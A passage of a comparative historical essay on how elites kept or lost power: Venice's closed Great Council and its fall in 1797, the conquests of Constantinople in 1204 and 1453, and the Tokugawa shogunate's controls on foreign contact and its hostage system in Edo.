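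Historians disagree about what caused the 1310 revolt. Some see it as resistance to the closure of the council, others as the result of personal grievances or a feud between clans. Venice had also just lost a war over Ferrara. The revolt's leaders already had seats in the council, so it was a split within the ruling group, and admitting new families could not have prevented it.

### The Council of Ten and Marino Faliero

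The Great Council declared martial law on 30 June 1310, and on 10 July a new committee, the Council of Ten, first met to track down the conspirators. It became permanent. It had its own police from 1319, and in 1328 it executed two brothers of the Barozzi family for plotting against the nobility. Puga and Trefler say that it was at first neither appointed by the Great Council nor accountable to it, and that as few as 20 families controlled it in the fourteenth century. In later centuries the Great Council elected the Ten each year and did not let them serve two terms in a row, which kept the committee itself from becoming a threat to the nobility.

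The Council of Ten's hardest case was a doge, Marino Faliero, who took office in 1354, when he was about seventy. The following April he plotted with shipyard workers and seamen to kill the leading nobles and make himself prince. Chroniclers later said he was furious about the light sentence given to a young nobleman who had insulted him, though that may be a legend. After some of the conspirators revealed the plot, the Ten added twenty other nobles to their number, tried Faliero, and had him beheaded in the palace on 17 April 1355, two days after the coup was due to start. A painted black cloth marks his place in the hall where the doges' portraits hang.

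Faliero had no troops of his own, and few nobles had anything to gain from joining him, so he had to recruit in the shipyards. A Byzantine general could promise his officers a share of the empire, but Faliero was asking his fellow nobles to give up a share they already had. Puga and Trefler treat his execution as the end of a violent half-century that the closure had probably caused.

### What the closing cost

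Before the closure, a poor man could get rich in sea trade through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money, and a merchant without capital took the goods abroad and traded them. The investor typically got 75 percent of the profit and the merchant 25 percent. The investor also bore any loss, up to the amount he had put in. Puga and Trefler found 381 of these contracts in 2,833 commercial documents and checked whether either party was a commoner, someone whose family had no seat in the council between 1261 and 1323.

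| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% (one contract) |

Two new laws coincided with the drop after 1323. One, passed in 1324, forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. The other reorganised the galleys, the fast, well-armed ships that carried silk, spices and bullion. Between 1321 and 1329 the state took over the convoys and auctioned the use of the ships to nobles only.

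The contract evidence is weaker than it looks. No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, the years in which the closure began. The totals imply that one notary, a priest named Felice de Merlis, recorded all 34 contracts from after 1323. Puga and Trefler rightly compared his records before and after, and found that commoners took part in 7 of 44 contracts up to 1323 and 1 of 34 later. A fall that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The galley law is stronger evidence because the exclusion is written into it.

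The galley trade then narrowed further, even among nobles. From 1495 to 1529, 30 men from 17 families held 38% of the shares in the ships. Financing a galley took several rich families, and they allied through marriage. Puga and Trefler mapped 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 and scored each family by how well connected its in-laws were. The 12 families that dominated the galleys were all in the top tenth, and every family in that top tenth had been in the top quarter for council seats before 1297. Controlling a convoy also let captains fix prices. In 1506 one merchant told his son to agree with the other captains to force down the price of wool in Valencia, and the captains then colluded again to raise it in Venice.

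Many of the other nobles became poor but kept their votes. From 1367 the Great Council had to approve candidates for government jobs, and between 1380 and 1420 it reserved particular posts for nobles in need. The reserved posts were expensive and probably did little for the quality of administration, but they gave poor nobles an income that depended on the republic.

The loss of mobility is well documented. Families left the council at 1.2% a year before the closure and 0.14% a year afterwards. The effect on trade is less certain. Puga and Trefler argue that the monopoly drove Venetians out of shipping and into manufacturing, and by the middle of the sixteenth century industry had overtaken maritime trade as the city's main source of wealth. But their data cover who traded, not how much they traded. Venetian trade recovered strongly after 1380, with the closure still in place, and Venice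 was a leading European producer of woollen cloth in the sixteenth century.

### Decline

Events abroad caused much of Venice's decline. Portuguese ships reached India around Africa in 1498, and over the next century the Dutch and English took over much of the trade in the Mediterranean itself. The Ottomans conquered Cyprus in 1571 and in 1669 completed the conquest of Crete, which Venice had held since shortly after the Fourth Crusade. Venice won the Peloponnese in the 1680s and lost it in 1715. The peace of 1718 left it with its mainland in northern Italy, the Dalmatian coast and the Ionian Islands. In 1719 Austria made Trieste, also at the head of the Adriatic, a free port.

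Venice had built its power on a war fleet, but its galleys could no longer face the large sailing warships of the Atlantic states. After 1718 it stayed neutral in every European war. Neutrality was sensible for a small state between Austria, France and Spain, and it saved a great deal of money. But by the 1790s it had left Venice with no allies and hardly any officers who had fought in a major war.

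Meanwhile the nobility shrank from about 2,500 adult men in the middle of the sixteenth century to about 1,200 in 1797. Plague was one reason, and the nobles' inheritance strategy was another. To keep an estate in one piece, brothers held it jointly and often only one of them married, so one childless marriage could end the line.

The council had to let people in again. Between 1646 and 1718 it sold hereditary membership to more than a hundred families, mostly for 100,000 ducats each, to pay for the wars against the Ottomans. The Manin family bought membership in 1651, and Ludovico Manin became the last doge in 1789. His background was unusual, since Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges after 1268 came from families that already had seats in 1297. In 1775 the council offered membership to forty noble families from the mainland, provided they were rich enough. Only about ten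 accepted, because a seat that men had died trying to win back in 1300 was no longer worth much to an outsider.

### The end in 1797

In 1796 Napoleon's army drove the Austrians across northern Italy, and both sides marched and fought on Venetian territory. Venice protested but remained neutral. In March 1797 Bergamo and Brescia threw out their Venetian governors with French help. In April the people of Verona rose against the French garrison and killed several hundred soldiers, and a Venetian fort fired on a French ship entering the lagoon and killed its captain. These attacks gave Napoleon the excuse he wanted to act against Venice. He had already signed a preliminary peace with Austria at Leoben on 18 April, and its secret clauses gave Austria most of the Venetian mainland.

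Napoleon declared war on 1 May and demanded a new constitution. That day the Great Council voted by 598 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to let its envoys discuss changes to the government. On 4 May it agreed by 704 to 12, with 26 abstentions, to arrest the commander of the fort and the three State Inquisitors, who ran the secret police.

On 12 May the council met to consider handing its power to a provisional government that would suit the French. A valid vote required 600 members, but the council went ahead with only 537. During the debate they heard gunfire outside, which turned out to be a farewell salute from loyal Dalmatian soldiers whom the government was sending home. The members rushed to vote, with 512 in favour, 20 against and 5 abstaining, and many left before anyone had announced the result. Crowds then cheered in the streets for St Mark, the republic's patron saint, and looted the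 houses of people they suspected of supporting France. French troops landed a few days later. In October France gave the city to Austria, whose soldiers arrived in January 1798.

### Conquest, lost nerve or a closed elite

The simplest explanation is that a much stronger power conquered Venice. The French army, whose new methods had already beaten Austria, was far stronger than any Venice could field. Venice had survived a comparable attack in 1509, when France, the Pope, the Holy Roman Emperor and the king of Aragon together beat its army at Agnadello and took nearly the whole mainland. It held on in the lagoon until its enemies fell out, and had recovered almost everything by 1517. In 1797 it could not wait for a similar quarrel, because France and Austria, the region's two great powers, had agreed to divide its territory.

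Venice could still have defended the lagoon for a while. It had more than ten thousand soldiers in and around the city, the French had no fleet there, and most guns of the time could not reach across the water. In 1848 the Venetians rebelled against Austria and held the city for seventeen months, until hunger, cholera and bombardment from the mainland forced them to surrender. So the nobles of 1797 probably had to choose between surrendering in May and surrendering some months later, with many more people dead.

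The vote to surrender is weaker evidence than it seems that Venice's nobles had lost the will to fight. They voted 512 to 20, without a quorum and believing that fighting had begun, which does look like panic, and the crowds outside were readier to resist than they were. But most rich nobles had their estates on the mainland, where the French already were, and surrender was the best hope of keeping them. There is better evidence of lost will from 1794, when the decisions were less desperate. Francesco Pesaro, a leading noble, persuaded the Senate, which was in charge of foreign policy, to arm the mainland in defence of its neutrality, but the government then did very little. Even that may have been due to thrift as much as loss of nerve.

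The closed elite affected the resources Venice had for war. Nobles in the mainland cities paid taxes to the republic for four centuries but had no say in its government, and some of them led the revolt in Brescia. The people of Verona had no vote either, but they fought for Venice. A broader ruling class might have kept more of the mainland loyal and maintained a better army there. It is very unlikely to have stopped Napoleon, who was overturning much larger states, some with more open elites than Venice's and some with less open ones.

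Venice therefore failed only one of the four requirements, holding off outside powers. It dealt with faction better than Egypt or Byzantium ever did, and its nobles stayed united to the end, including in the vote to dissolve themselves. The closed elite better explains why nobody restored the regime than why it fell. Native kings or generals had restored Egypt and Byzantium after earlier conquests because the throne was still worth winning. When the Venetians regained control of their city in 1848, they elected an assembly by a wide male vote instead of reviving the Great Council.

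## The conquests of Constantinople in 1204 and 1453

Foreign armies took Constantinople twice while it was the Byzantine capital. Crusaders who came on Venetian ships took it in 1204, and the Ottomans, a Turkish dynasty from north-western Anatolia, took it in 1453. Each conquest followed a quarrel over the throne, which began nine years earlier in the first case and more than a century earlier in the second.

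### A fleet the crusaders could not pay for

In 1195 Alexios III deposed his brother, the emperor Isaac II, had him blinded and took the throne. He held Isaac and Isaac's son, also called Alexios, in Constantinople. The son escaped by ship in about 1201 and went to Germany, where his sister was married to King Philip.

Meanwhile, nobles in France and Flanders were preparing the Fourth Crusade, which was to land in Egypt and then retake Jerusalem. The main western eyewitness accounts are *Memoirs or Chronicle of The Fourth Crusade and The Conquest of Constantinople* (translated 1908) by Geoffrey of Villehardouin, who helped to hire the fleet, and *The Capture of Constantinople* by Robert de Clari, an ordinary knight. Both men were on the winning side, and Villehardouin also had his own decisions to defend.

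In 1201 Venice agreed to carry 4,500 knights with their horses, 9,000 squires and 20,000 foot soldiers, and to feed them for nine months. At four marks a horse and two marks a man, the price was 85,000 marks, or about 20 tonnes of silver. The crusaders' envoys had overestimated how many people would come. By de Clari's figures, only about 1,000 of an expected 4,000 knights reached Venice, because many had sailed from other ports. The barons borrowed what they could and handed over their gold and silver plate, but they still owed 34,000 marks according to Villehardouin, or 36,000 according to de Clari.

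The doge, Enrico Dandolo, let the crusaders postpone their debt if they first helped him take Zara, an Adriatic port that the king of Hungary had won from Venice. They captured it in November 1202, although its people were Christians and an abbot had forbidden the attack in the pope's name.

At Zara, envoys brought an offer from Isaac's son. If the army put him on the throne, he would pay it 200,000 marks, feed it, send 10,000 men to Egypt for a year, keep 500 knights in the Holy Land for the rest of his life, and place the Byzantine Church under the pope. The money alone was more than twice the price of the fleet. Even so, only twelve crusaders would swear to the agreement, and many others left the army.

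Historians have long argued over whether Venice planned to divert the crusade. In de Clari's account, the doge said that Greece was rich in food and that the army needed only a "sufficient excuse" to go there, and one of the leaders then mentioned the young Alexios. If that is right, the army was already looking for somewhere to plunder. But Constantinople was a far more dangerous target than Zara, and many crusaders were uneasy about fighting Christians. Alexios's claim to the throne made the attack look like the restoration of a rightful heir and gave the army hope that the city would open its gates. Without the coup of 1195, the crusaders would have had no heir to restore and no promise of 200,000 marks.

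### The unpaid half

The crusaders reached Constantinople in June 1203 and took Alexios close to the walls on a galley to show him to the people, but nobody declared support for him. They then captured the tower that held one end of the harbour chain, and on 17 July the Venetians seized 25 towers on the harbour side. The emperor, Alexios III, marched out with what Villehardouin describes as forty divisions against the crusaders' six, but turned back without attacking. He fled that night with as much treasure as he could carry.

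The people left in charge changed the emperor, as Byzantines often did in a crisis. They brought the blind Isaac out of prison and put him back on the throne, which removed the crusaders' stated reason for being there. In an ordinary usurpation, that would probably have settled the matter, because the winner could pay his supporters over time with offices and tax revenue. But Isaac's son had promised the crusaders a huge sum in silver, and they meant to leave as soon as they had it. Isaac told their envoys that the terms were very onerous and that he did not see how to meet them, but he confirmed them anyway. His son became co-emperor as Alexios IV on 1 August.

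According to de Clari, Alexios IV paid 100,000 marks. Venice took half under its agreement to share the army's gains, and another 36,000 to settle the debt for the ships, which left the crusaders with 14,000. Villehardouin blames the emperor's arrogance for the delays in payment that followed. The Byzantine historian Niketas Choniates, who was in the city, records that the emperor was melting down church silver to pay the crusaders, so he had probably run out of money.

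Alexios also had little hold on the provinces, where he might have collected more. He told the barons that the Greeks hated him because of them and would kill him if they left, and asked them to stay until March. Some of the barons then escorted him through the countryside to bring it under his control. Villehardouin estimated that the ruler of Bulgaria, who had rebelled against the empire, already held nearly half the land west of the straits.

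Over the winter the payments dwindled and stopped. The crusaders sent envoys to threaten Alexios in his palace, and the Byzantines sent burning ships against the Venetian fleet. In late January 1204 a courtier named Alexios Doukas arrested the emperor in his bed and took the throne as Alexios V. He later strangled the deposed emperor, and Isaac died at about the same time. The coup removed the only people who had promised to pay. The crusaders' clergy declared that a murderer had no right to rule and that the war was just.

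The first assault, on 9 April 1204, failed. The Venetians had sent one ship against each tower, and the men on each ship's ladders were outnumbered. On 12 April they tied the ships together in pairs, and a strong wind drove two of them so close to the harbour wall that men could climb onto a tower. Others broke open the gates. Alexios V fled that night, and the next morning the crusaders found nobody to fight. Villehardouin claims that 20,000 armed men conquered 400,000 people.

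The main sums, from Villehardouin unless the table names de Clari, were as follows.

| Date | Promise, debt or payment | Marks of silver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1201 | Price of the Venetian fleet | 85,000 |
| 1202 | Crusaders' remaining debt to Venice | 34,000 (de Clari: 36,000) |
| Winter 1202–1203 | Alexios's promise to the army | 200,000 |
| From August 1203 | Alexios's payments | 100,000 (de Clari) |
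| April 1204 | Spoils that crusaders and Venetians divided openly | At least 300,000 |

Succession was therefore the first requirement to fail, in 1195, and that failure brought the outside army to Constantinople. Enforcement had weakened too, since the emperor no longer controlled much of the Balkans. But the Bulgarians did not take the capital, and the crusaders probably would not have tried without a claimant to the throne.

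### Partition and recovery

The crusaders and Venetians had agreed in March how to divide the empire. Six men from each side would elect an emperor, who would receive a quarter of the empire. Venice and the other crusaders would each receive three-eighths. The electors chose Baldwin, count of Flanders. His main rival, Boniface of Montferrat, received Thessalonica, the empire's second city, and within months the two were at war over it. Historians call the new state the Latin Empire.

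The Latin Empire never controlled most of the old Byzantine Empire. Byzantine nobles set up their own states at Nicaea in north-western Anatolia, in Epirus in north-western Greece, and at Trebizond on the Black Sea. Nicaea had an emperor and a patriarch, and its rulers slowly took back territory on both sides of the straits. In July 1261 one of their generals, Alexios Strategopoulos, approached Constantinople with a small force while the Venetian fleet and most of the garrison were away on a raid. Local people showed his men a way in at night, and the last Latin emperor escaped by sea. Michael VIII, who shared the throne of Nicaea with the child emperor John IV, entered the city three weeks later.

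The empire Michael restored was much smaller than the one the crusaders had broken up. Epirus and Trebizond stayed outside it, Venice kept Crete, and western lords held much of southern Greece. Michael spent heavily on keeping western rulers from retaking Constantinople, which left less for defending Anatolia. Turkish rulers, the Ottomans among them, conquered nearly all that was left of Byzantine Anatolia between about 1300 and 1337.

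### The civil wars and the crossing to Europe

Rival members of the ruling family and its in-laws fought four civil wars between 1321 and 1379.

| War | Rivals | Loss during or soon after the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1321–1328 | Andronikos II and his grandson Andronikos III | The Ottomans took Bursa, in Anatolia, in 1326 |
| 1341–1347 | Regents for the child emperor John V and the general John Kantakouzenos | Serbia took most of Macedonia |
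| 1352–1357 | John V and the Kantakouzenos family | The Ottomans took Gallipoli in 1354 |
| 1373–1379 | John V and his son Andronikos IV | Andronikos gave Gallipoli back to the Ottomans |

The second civil war did the most damage. Andronikos III died in 1341, leaving a nine-year-old son and no agreement on who should govern for him. When the boy's mother and the patriarch shut out Kantakouzenos, the late emperor's closest adviser, he had his own troops acclaim him emperor. Both sides hired foreign soldiers and paid them partly by letting them plunder. In 1343 the empress pawned the crown jewels to Venice for 30,000 ducats, and no emperor ever redeemed them. Kantakouzenos married a daughter to the Ottoman ruler Orhan in return for troops, and won in 1347.

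The Black Death reached Constantinople in the same year, and Kantakouzenos lost a son to it. It also killed Ottoman subjects, so it can't by itself explain why the empire shrank while the Ottoman state grew, but the empire probably suffered more because it had been reduced mostly to ports and coastal towns. The empire had also lost trade to the Genoese. The contemporary historian Nikephoros Gregoras put the annual customs revenue of Galata, the Genoese colony across the harbour, at 200,000 gold coins and Constantinople's at 30,000. When Kantakouzenos built a fleet to win the trade back, the Genoese destroyed it.

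Ottoman troops who came to Europe to fight for Kantakouzenos in the third war received a small fort near Gallipoli as a base. In March 1354 an earthquake brought down Gallipoli's walls, and Orhan's son occupied the town, which controlled the crossing from Asia to Europe. Kantakouzenos offered to buy it back, but Orhan refused, and Kantakouzenos lost the throne later that year. A western expedition recaptured the town for the Byzantines in 1366, but ten years later Andronikos IV gave it to the Ottomans in return for help overthrowing his father.

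It is less clear which requirement failed first in 1453 than in 1204. Turkish rulers had taken most of Anatolia before the worst of the civil wars, which was a failure to hold off outside powers. But the Ottomans had no strong fleet in the 1350s, and they gained their foothold in Europe because Byzantines fighting for the throne had invited them over and given them a fortress in return for their help. So in the European lands, which were all the empire had left, succession failed first.

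The empire lost most of its remaining land within a generation. The Ottomans took Adrianople, the main city of Thrace, in the 1360s, and by the 1370s the emperors were paying them tribute and sending soldiers to fight in their wars. Thessalonica surrendered to them in 1387. In the 1390s the empire was little more than Constantinople, part of southern Greece and a few islands.

### Help from the West

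The emperors' best hope was a crusade, which usually required obedience to the pope. John V became a Catholic in Rome in 1369 and received almost no help in return. From 1399, Manuel II spent more than three years touring Italy, France and England to ask for help. In 1439 John VIII and most of his bishops accepted a union of the two churches at the Council of Florence. Many of his subjects rejected it, partly because they remembered what a western army had done to the city in 1204.

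*Not with a Crash but a Siege*, Filbin's review of Kaldellis's 2026 book on the 1453 siege, lists Western indifference among the causes of the fall, but Western rulers did send armies. The Ottomans destroyed one at Nicopolis, on the Danube, in 1396, and another at Varna, on the Black Sea, in 1444. After Varna, few rulers were willing to try again.

Invasion from the east and trouble in the Ottoman ruling family helped Constantinople survive. Sultan Bayezid I blockaded it from 1394 until 1402, when the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated and captured him. Bayezid's sons then fought each other for eleven years, and the Byzantines recovered some territory by backing one against another. In 1421 the Byzantines backed a rival to the new sultan, Murad II. He besieged the city the next year in revenge, until his younger brother's revolt drew him away.

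Mehmed II, who became sultan in 1451, began his reign by having his infant half-brother killed. The one other claimant, a relative named Orhan, was living in Constantinople. The emperor, Constantine XI, asked for more money for Orhan's upkeep and hinted that he might release him. This might have worked in earlier decades, but it helped persuade Mehmed to attack. Macmillan's *1453 in Constantinople* notes that taking the city would also rid him of Orhan.

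### The siege of 1453

In 1452 Mehmed built a fortress on the Bosporus, north of the city, so that his guns could stop ships from the Black Sea. A Hungarian gun-founder named Orban had already offered to work for Constantine, who could not afford him. Orban then went to Mehmed and promised him a gun that could break the city's walls.

The siege began on 6 April 1453 and lasted 53 days. The numbers on each side are uncertain, especially for the Ottomans. Two men who were inside the city, the Venetian surgeon Nicolò Barbaro and Archbishop Leonard of Chios, put the Ottoman army at 160,000 and more than 300,000 respectively. Modern estimates are much lower, and many are around 80,000. EBSCO's *Siege of Constantinople (1453)* gives about 120,000 Ottomans against 7,000 defenders, a ratio of about 17 to one. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Siege and the Fall of Constantinople in 1453* (2012),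 a review of the book of that title, puts the ratio at about ten to one. The defenders' numbers are better known because Constantine ordered a census of men who could fight. It found fewer than 5,000 Greeks. Perhaps 2,000 foreigners joined them, including 700 men under the Genoese commander Giovanni Giustiniani.

The land walls ran for about six kilometres between the sea and the harbour. An attacker had to cross a ditch, then a low wall, an outer wall and an inner wall. The inner wall, according to World History Encyclopedia's *1453*, was almost 5 metres thick and 12 metres high, with 96 towers. The defences were about 60 metres deep and rose 30 metres from the ditch to the top of the inner wall. The 7,000 defenders could provide barely more than one man per metre of land wall, even if all of them were on duty at once and none guarded the much longer sea walls. They could not man both main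 walls, so they chose the outer one.

Constantine assigned the Venetians to defend the harbour and Giustiniani to defend the weakest part of the land walls. A floating barrier of wooden blocks and iron chain closed the harbour, so most of the defenders could stay on the land side.

Mehmed's largest guns, called bombards, fired stone balls that weighed 600 pounds by one estimate and 1,200 by another. University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453* says it took 60 oxen and over 400 men to drag the biggest to Constantinople from a foundry 150 miles away. It was inaccurate, like the other large guns, and took three hours to reload, so a crew working day and night could have fired at most about 420 shots during the siege. Smaller guns fired more often. Between the large guns' shots, the defenders filled gaps in the walls with earth, timber and barrels.

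On 20 April three Genoese ships and one of the emperor's fought their way through the Ottoman fleet with supplies and reinforcements. Two days later, Mehmed had about seventy of his smaller ships hauled over the hill behind Galata on greased logs and launched in the harbour, behind the barrier. The defenders tried to burn the ships but failed, and now had to post men on the harbour walls as well. Ottoman miners dug under the land walls, but the defenders found and destroyed the tunnels. They also blew up a siege tower.

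By late May, Mehmed was under pressure too. In Greek Reporter's *Why Constantinople's Fall Was Not Inevitable* (2026), Kaldellis says that every extra day of the siege added to its cost, and that a surviving letter shows quarrels and doubts in the Ottoman camp. The chief minister, Halil Pasha, wanted to lift the siege, but Mehmed decided on one more general assault.

The final assault began before dawn on 29 May 1453. Irregular troops attacked first, then regulars from Anatolia, and finally the janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry. The first two waves failed. During the third, a shot wounded Giustiniani and he left the wall. Many of his men followed him, and the janissaries broke through at the section he had been defending. According to one account, other soldiers had already slipped in through a small gate that had been left open. Constantine died in the fighting. The Ottoman army looted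 the city, and Kaldellis writes that it enslaved and removed the whole population.

### Whether the guns decided it

Kaldellis thinks that cannon decided the siege of 1453. Nobody had broken through the land walls in a thousand years, and in his view the Ottomans did so only because two months of bombardment had reduced part of them to rubble. The Greek historian Kritovoulos, a contemporary of Mehmed, called the Ottoman tunnels a useless expense because cannon had decided everything, according to the historian Alexander Vasiliev on the website Ellopos.

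Marios Philippides and Walter Hanak, whose book is reviewed in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They hold that gunpowder had little to do with the fall, and that Mehmed succeeded because he kept changing his tactics and because Giustiniani left the wall. The reviewer replies that a sultan who kept changing plans may have been a poor planner, and asks why so large an army needed almost eight weeks to take the city.

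In *War-Winning Weapons?*, Agoston (2013) cautions against giving guns too much credit for victories in this period. Few states could make large bombards, which were hard to move, and gunners and powder often ran short. Castles more commonly surrendered because they lacked defenders, food or a relief army. Constantinople was short of defenders and had no relief army coming in time, so it could have fallen even without the new weapons.

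Comparing four sieges by the same dynasty within 35 years helps to separate the effect of guns from that of numbers.

| Siege | Ottoman guns | Help for the defenders | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constantinople, 1422 | Early cannon | None of any size | The sultan left to fight his brother |
| Hexamilion wall, southern Greece, 1446 | Cannon | None | The Ottomans broke through in two weeks |
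| Constantinople, 1453 | Large bombards | Four ships in April | The Ottomans took the city after 53 days |
| Belgrade, 1456 | Large bombards | A Hungarian army and thousands of crusaders | The Ottomans retreated after 18 days |

The sieges of 1422 and 1453 together suggest that guns mattered. In 1422, according to an eyewitness quoted by the blog HistoryArch, seventy shots from the largest Ottoman cannon hit a cracked, neglected tower and did no harm. In 1453, guns broke the same line of walls. The siege of Belgrade, which *The Art of Renaissance Warfare* uses to test how much the guns explain, suggests that they were not enough. The sultan who took Constantinople brought the same kind of guns to Belgrade and breached its walls, but the relieving army had filled the town with men, and they drove the janissaries out.

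The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Giustiniani's wound mattered because he was holding a makeshift barricade where the outer wall had been, and his men's departure mattered because there was nobody to replace them. The few defenders would probably have held out behind intact walls, as they had before, and with ten thousand more soldiers they might have held the rubble.

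Kaldellis calls the outcome of the 1453 siege very close and argues that Constantinople had adapted to life as a trading city inside Ottoman territory. The Spectator's *The Byzantine empire ends in an orgy of rape and slaughter* doubts that readers who know the story will be surprised that the siege was close. Even if Mehmed had failed, the empire might not have survived much longer, because his successors would have controlled both sides of the straits and could have tried again. Ottoman forces attacked or blockaded the city four times between 1394 and 1453. A city with a two-in-three chance of surviving each siege would have about a 30% chance of surviving three more.

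### Why there was no second recovery

In 1204 about 20,000 conquerors had to hold an empire whose nobles, bishops and tax officials were still at work in provinces the conquerors had not reached. In 1453 the conqueror, Mehmed, already ruled nearly all of those provinces. Only southern Greece, under Constantine's brothers Thomas and Demetrios, and the separate state of Trebizond remained. The brothers fought each other, and Mehmed conquered their lands in 1460 and Trebizond in 1461.

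Mehmed rebuilt Constantinople as his capital, filled it with settlers and called himself Caesar of the Romans, but the Byzantine way of choosing an emperor did not return. His sons fought for the throne as Ottoman princes, and nobody expected the army, senate and people of Constantinople to acclaim the winner. Thomas's son Andreas lived in Rome on a papal pension, and in 1494 he sold his claim to the Byzantine throne to the king of France.

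## Controlling foreign contact: Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, faced a danger similar to one in Byzantium's last centuries, when rivals for the throne kept hiring foreign soldiers and paying them with the empire's money and land. In Japan, the lords of some 260 domains might have found weapons or allies abroad. The shoguns controlled the country's dealings with foreigners and made the lords spend half their time in Edo, the shoguns' capital (now Tokyo). Both controls lasted more than two centuries but gave way within about ten years of an American fleet's arrival in 1853.

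### A government with a quarter of the land

Japanese lords had been at war with one another since 1467. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and took the title of shogun three years later. According to *Sankin Kotai* (Amyx 1997), his family then held about a quarter of the country's land. On the rest, lords called daimyo kept their own soldiers and courts and collected their own taxes, and their combined armies were far larger than the shogun's.

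The shoguns ranked the lords by their relationship to the Tokugawa, with relatives first. "Inner" lords, whose families had served Ieyasu before the battle of Sekigahara, filled the government posts and held land near Edo and along the main roads. "Outer" lords had submitted later, could not hold office, and mostly lived far from Edo. Several of the richest outer lords had fought for Ieyasu, although Amyx describes the group as the men who had fought against him. The domains of Satsuma, in the far south-west, and Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, had been on the losing side and later brought the regime down. Chōshū's ruling family had lost about two-thirds of its land after the battle.

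### The edicts of the 1630s

According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450–1770*, Portuguese traders and missionaries had fortified the port of Nagasaki by 1585, and relied on lords they had won over to press their followers to convert. The shogunate banned Christianity nationwide in 1614, when Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. Its main objection was political, since Christians might put a foreign church before their lord, and a Christian lord might find allies in Spain or Portugal.

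Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate sent five sets of orders to its magistrates in Nagasaki. The 1635 set, translated in *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis 2012), has 17 articles. It imposed the death penalty on any Japanese person who went abroad or came home after living abroad, and it offered 100 pieces of silver to anyone who informed on a high-ranking priest. The 1636 set raised the reward to 200 or 300 pieces (*Text of the Sakoku (Closed Country) Edict of June 1636*, University of Pittsburgh).

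Most of the other articles of 1635 regulated trade. Ships had to leave by a fixed date, and merchants from five cities shared the raw silk at a set price. Samurai could not buy foreign goods from Chinese merchants in Nagasaki, which made it harder for a lord's men to buy arms. The travel ban came within about a month of a revised code of conduct for the lords, according to SamuraiWiki's online timeline *1635*.

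In 1637 peasants near Nagasaki, many of them Christians, rose against their lords. The shogunate sent about 120,000 men with cannon, and nearly all of the estimated 37,000 rebels and family members died. The last edict, in 1639, banned Portuguese ships altogether and ordered officials to destroy any that came and behead everyone aboard. When the Portuguese in Macau sent an embassy the next year to ask for trade, the shogunate executed 61 of its members.

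### Managed contact

Tokugawa Japan continued trade and diplomacy through four places, though textbooks long described it as *sakoku*, the "closed country". Toby (1984), in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan*, argued that it was much less isolated than that term suggests, and that the shoguns used foreign relations to make their rule look legitimate and to keep the country secure.

| Place | Who ran it | Foreign partners |
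| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagasaki | The shogunate | Dutch and Chinese merchants |
| Tsushima, an island near Korea | The lord of Tsushima | Korea, through a trading station at Pusan |
| Satsuma | The lord of Satsuma | The Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa) and, through it, China |
| Matsumae, in the far north | The lord of Matsumae | The Ainu, the people of what is now Hokkaido |

The evidence for Toby's view is strong. Vaporis reports that the shogunate expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch assured it they could replace the lost trade, and that trade with Korea and China then increased. That trade fell in the eighteenth century, mainly because officials worried about how much silver and copper was leaving the country. Korean embassies travelled to Edo in long processions, which let the shogun show the lords that a foreign king recognised him. *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu’s Refusal to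 Open the Ryukyus* (*bakufu* means the shogunate) notes that the shogunate also gained prestige from Ryukyu's subordination. The Dutch had to hand in regular reports on world events, so the shogunate had some idea of what was happening in Europe.

The travel ban fits this account less well. The Association for Asian Studies argues that Japan was never uniquely closed, and that people had little reason to go abroad once the economy was growing at home. But the death penalty for coming home would have kept most people in Japan even if they had wanted to leave.

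Toby's view also helps explain how the policy protected the regime. The shogunate could tolerate foreigners as long as it decided who met them. Its control had gaps, since lords ran three of the four places of contact and some of these lords smuggled. Satsuma, one of the domains with most reason to resent the Tokugawa, had its own supply of Chinese goods for over two centuries.

From about 1801, as Russian and British ships appeared offshore, officials began to call the policy *sakoku* and to describe it as a sacred law of the dynasty's founders that only the shogunate could change. They wanted to keep the lords out of foreign affairs, but the claim made any later concession look like a betrayal of the founders.

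### Hostages in Edo

Under the system of alternate attendance, each lord had to spend every other year in Edo and keep his wife and heir there permanently. The shogunate made this the law in 1635, but Amyx notes that many lords had already built houses in Edo and voluntarily sent hostages after Sekigahara. Guards at road barriers checked for guns going into Edo and women leaving it.

*Lordly Pageantry* (Vaporis 2005) estimates that by the early eighteenth century 250,000–300,000 people lived in the domains' compounds in Edo, 20–30% of the city's population. A picture scroll of one great lord's journey shows a procession of about 1,320 men.

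The shogun is usually said to have kept the lords obedient by holding their families hostage. Amyx argues that the system also suited the lords. Before 1600, lords exchanged hostages with their neighbours to guarantee good behaviour, but a lord had only one wife and a few children, so he could reassure only a few neighbours this way. Once all the hostages lived in Edo, one family guaranteed a lord's conduct towards everyone. An attack on Edo would also have endangered every other lord's family, so each lord had a reason to watch the others.

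This account neatly explains why no lord wanted to move first, but we would also expect peace if the lords were simply afraid. Amyx treats the lack of any serious test as a sign of stability, and admits that parts of her model have an after-the-fact quality. She also credits a norm of benevolent rule with restraining the shoguns, but the early shoguns confiscated or reduced some two hundred domains in about a century, so that restraint came late.

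Estimates of the cost vary by domain, but travel alone commonly took something like 5–20% of annual revenue, and travel and the Edo household together often took half or more. The shogunate repeatedly told domains to spend less on the journeys, according to *Exploring Japan’s “Sankin Kōtai” System*, an article on Nippon.com, though historians have often assumed that the shoguns meant to ruin the lords. Rivalry among the lords probably did more to raise the cost than any such intention, since rank determined where a lord sat in the shogun's palace and who gave way on the road. Whatever the intention, lords who spent their money in Edo had less to spend on armies.

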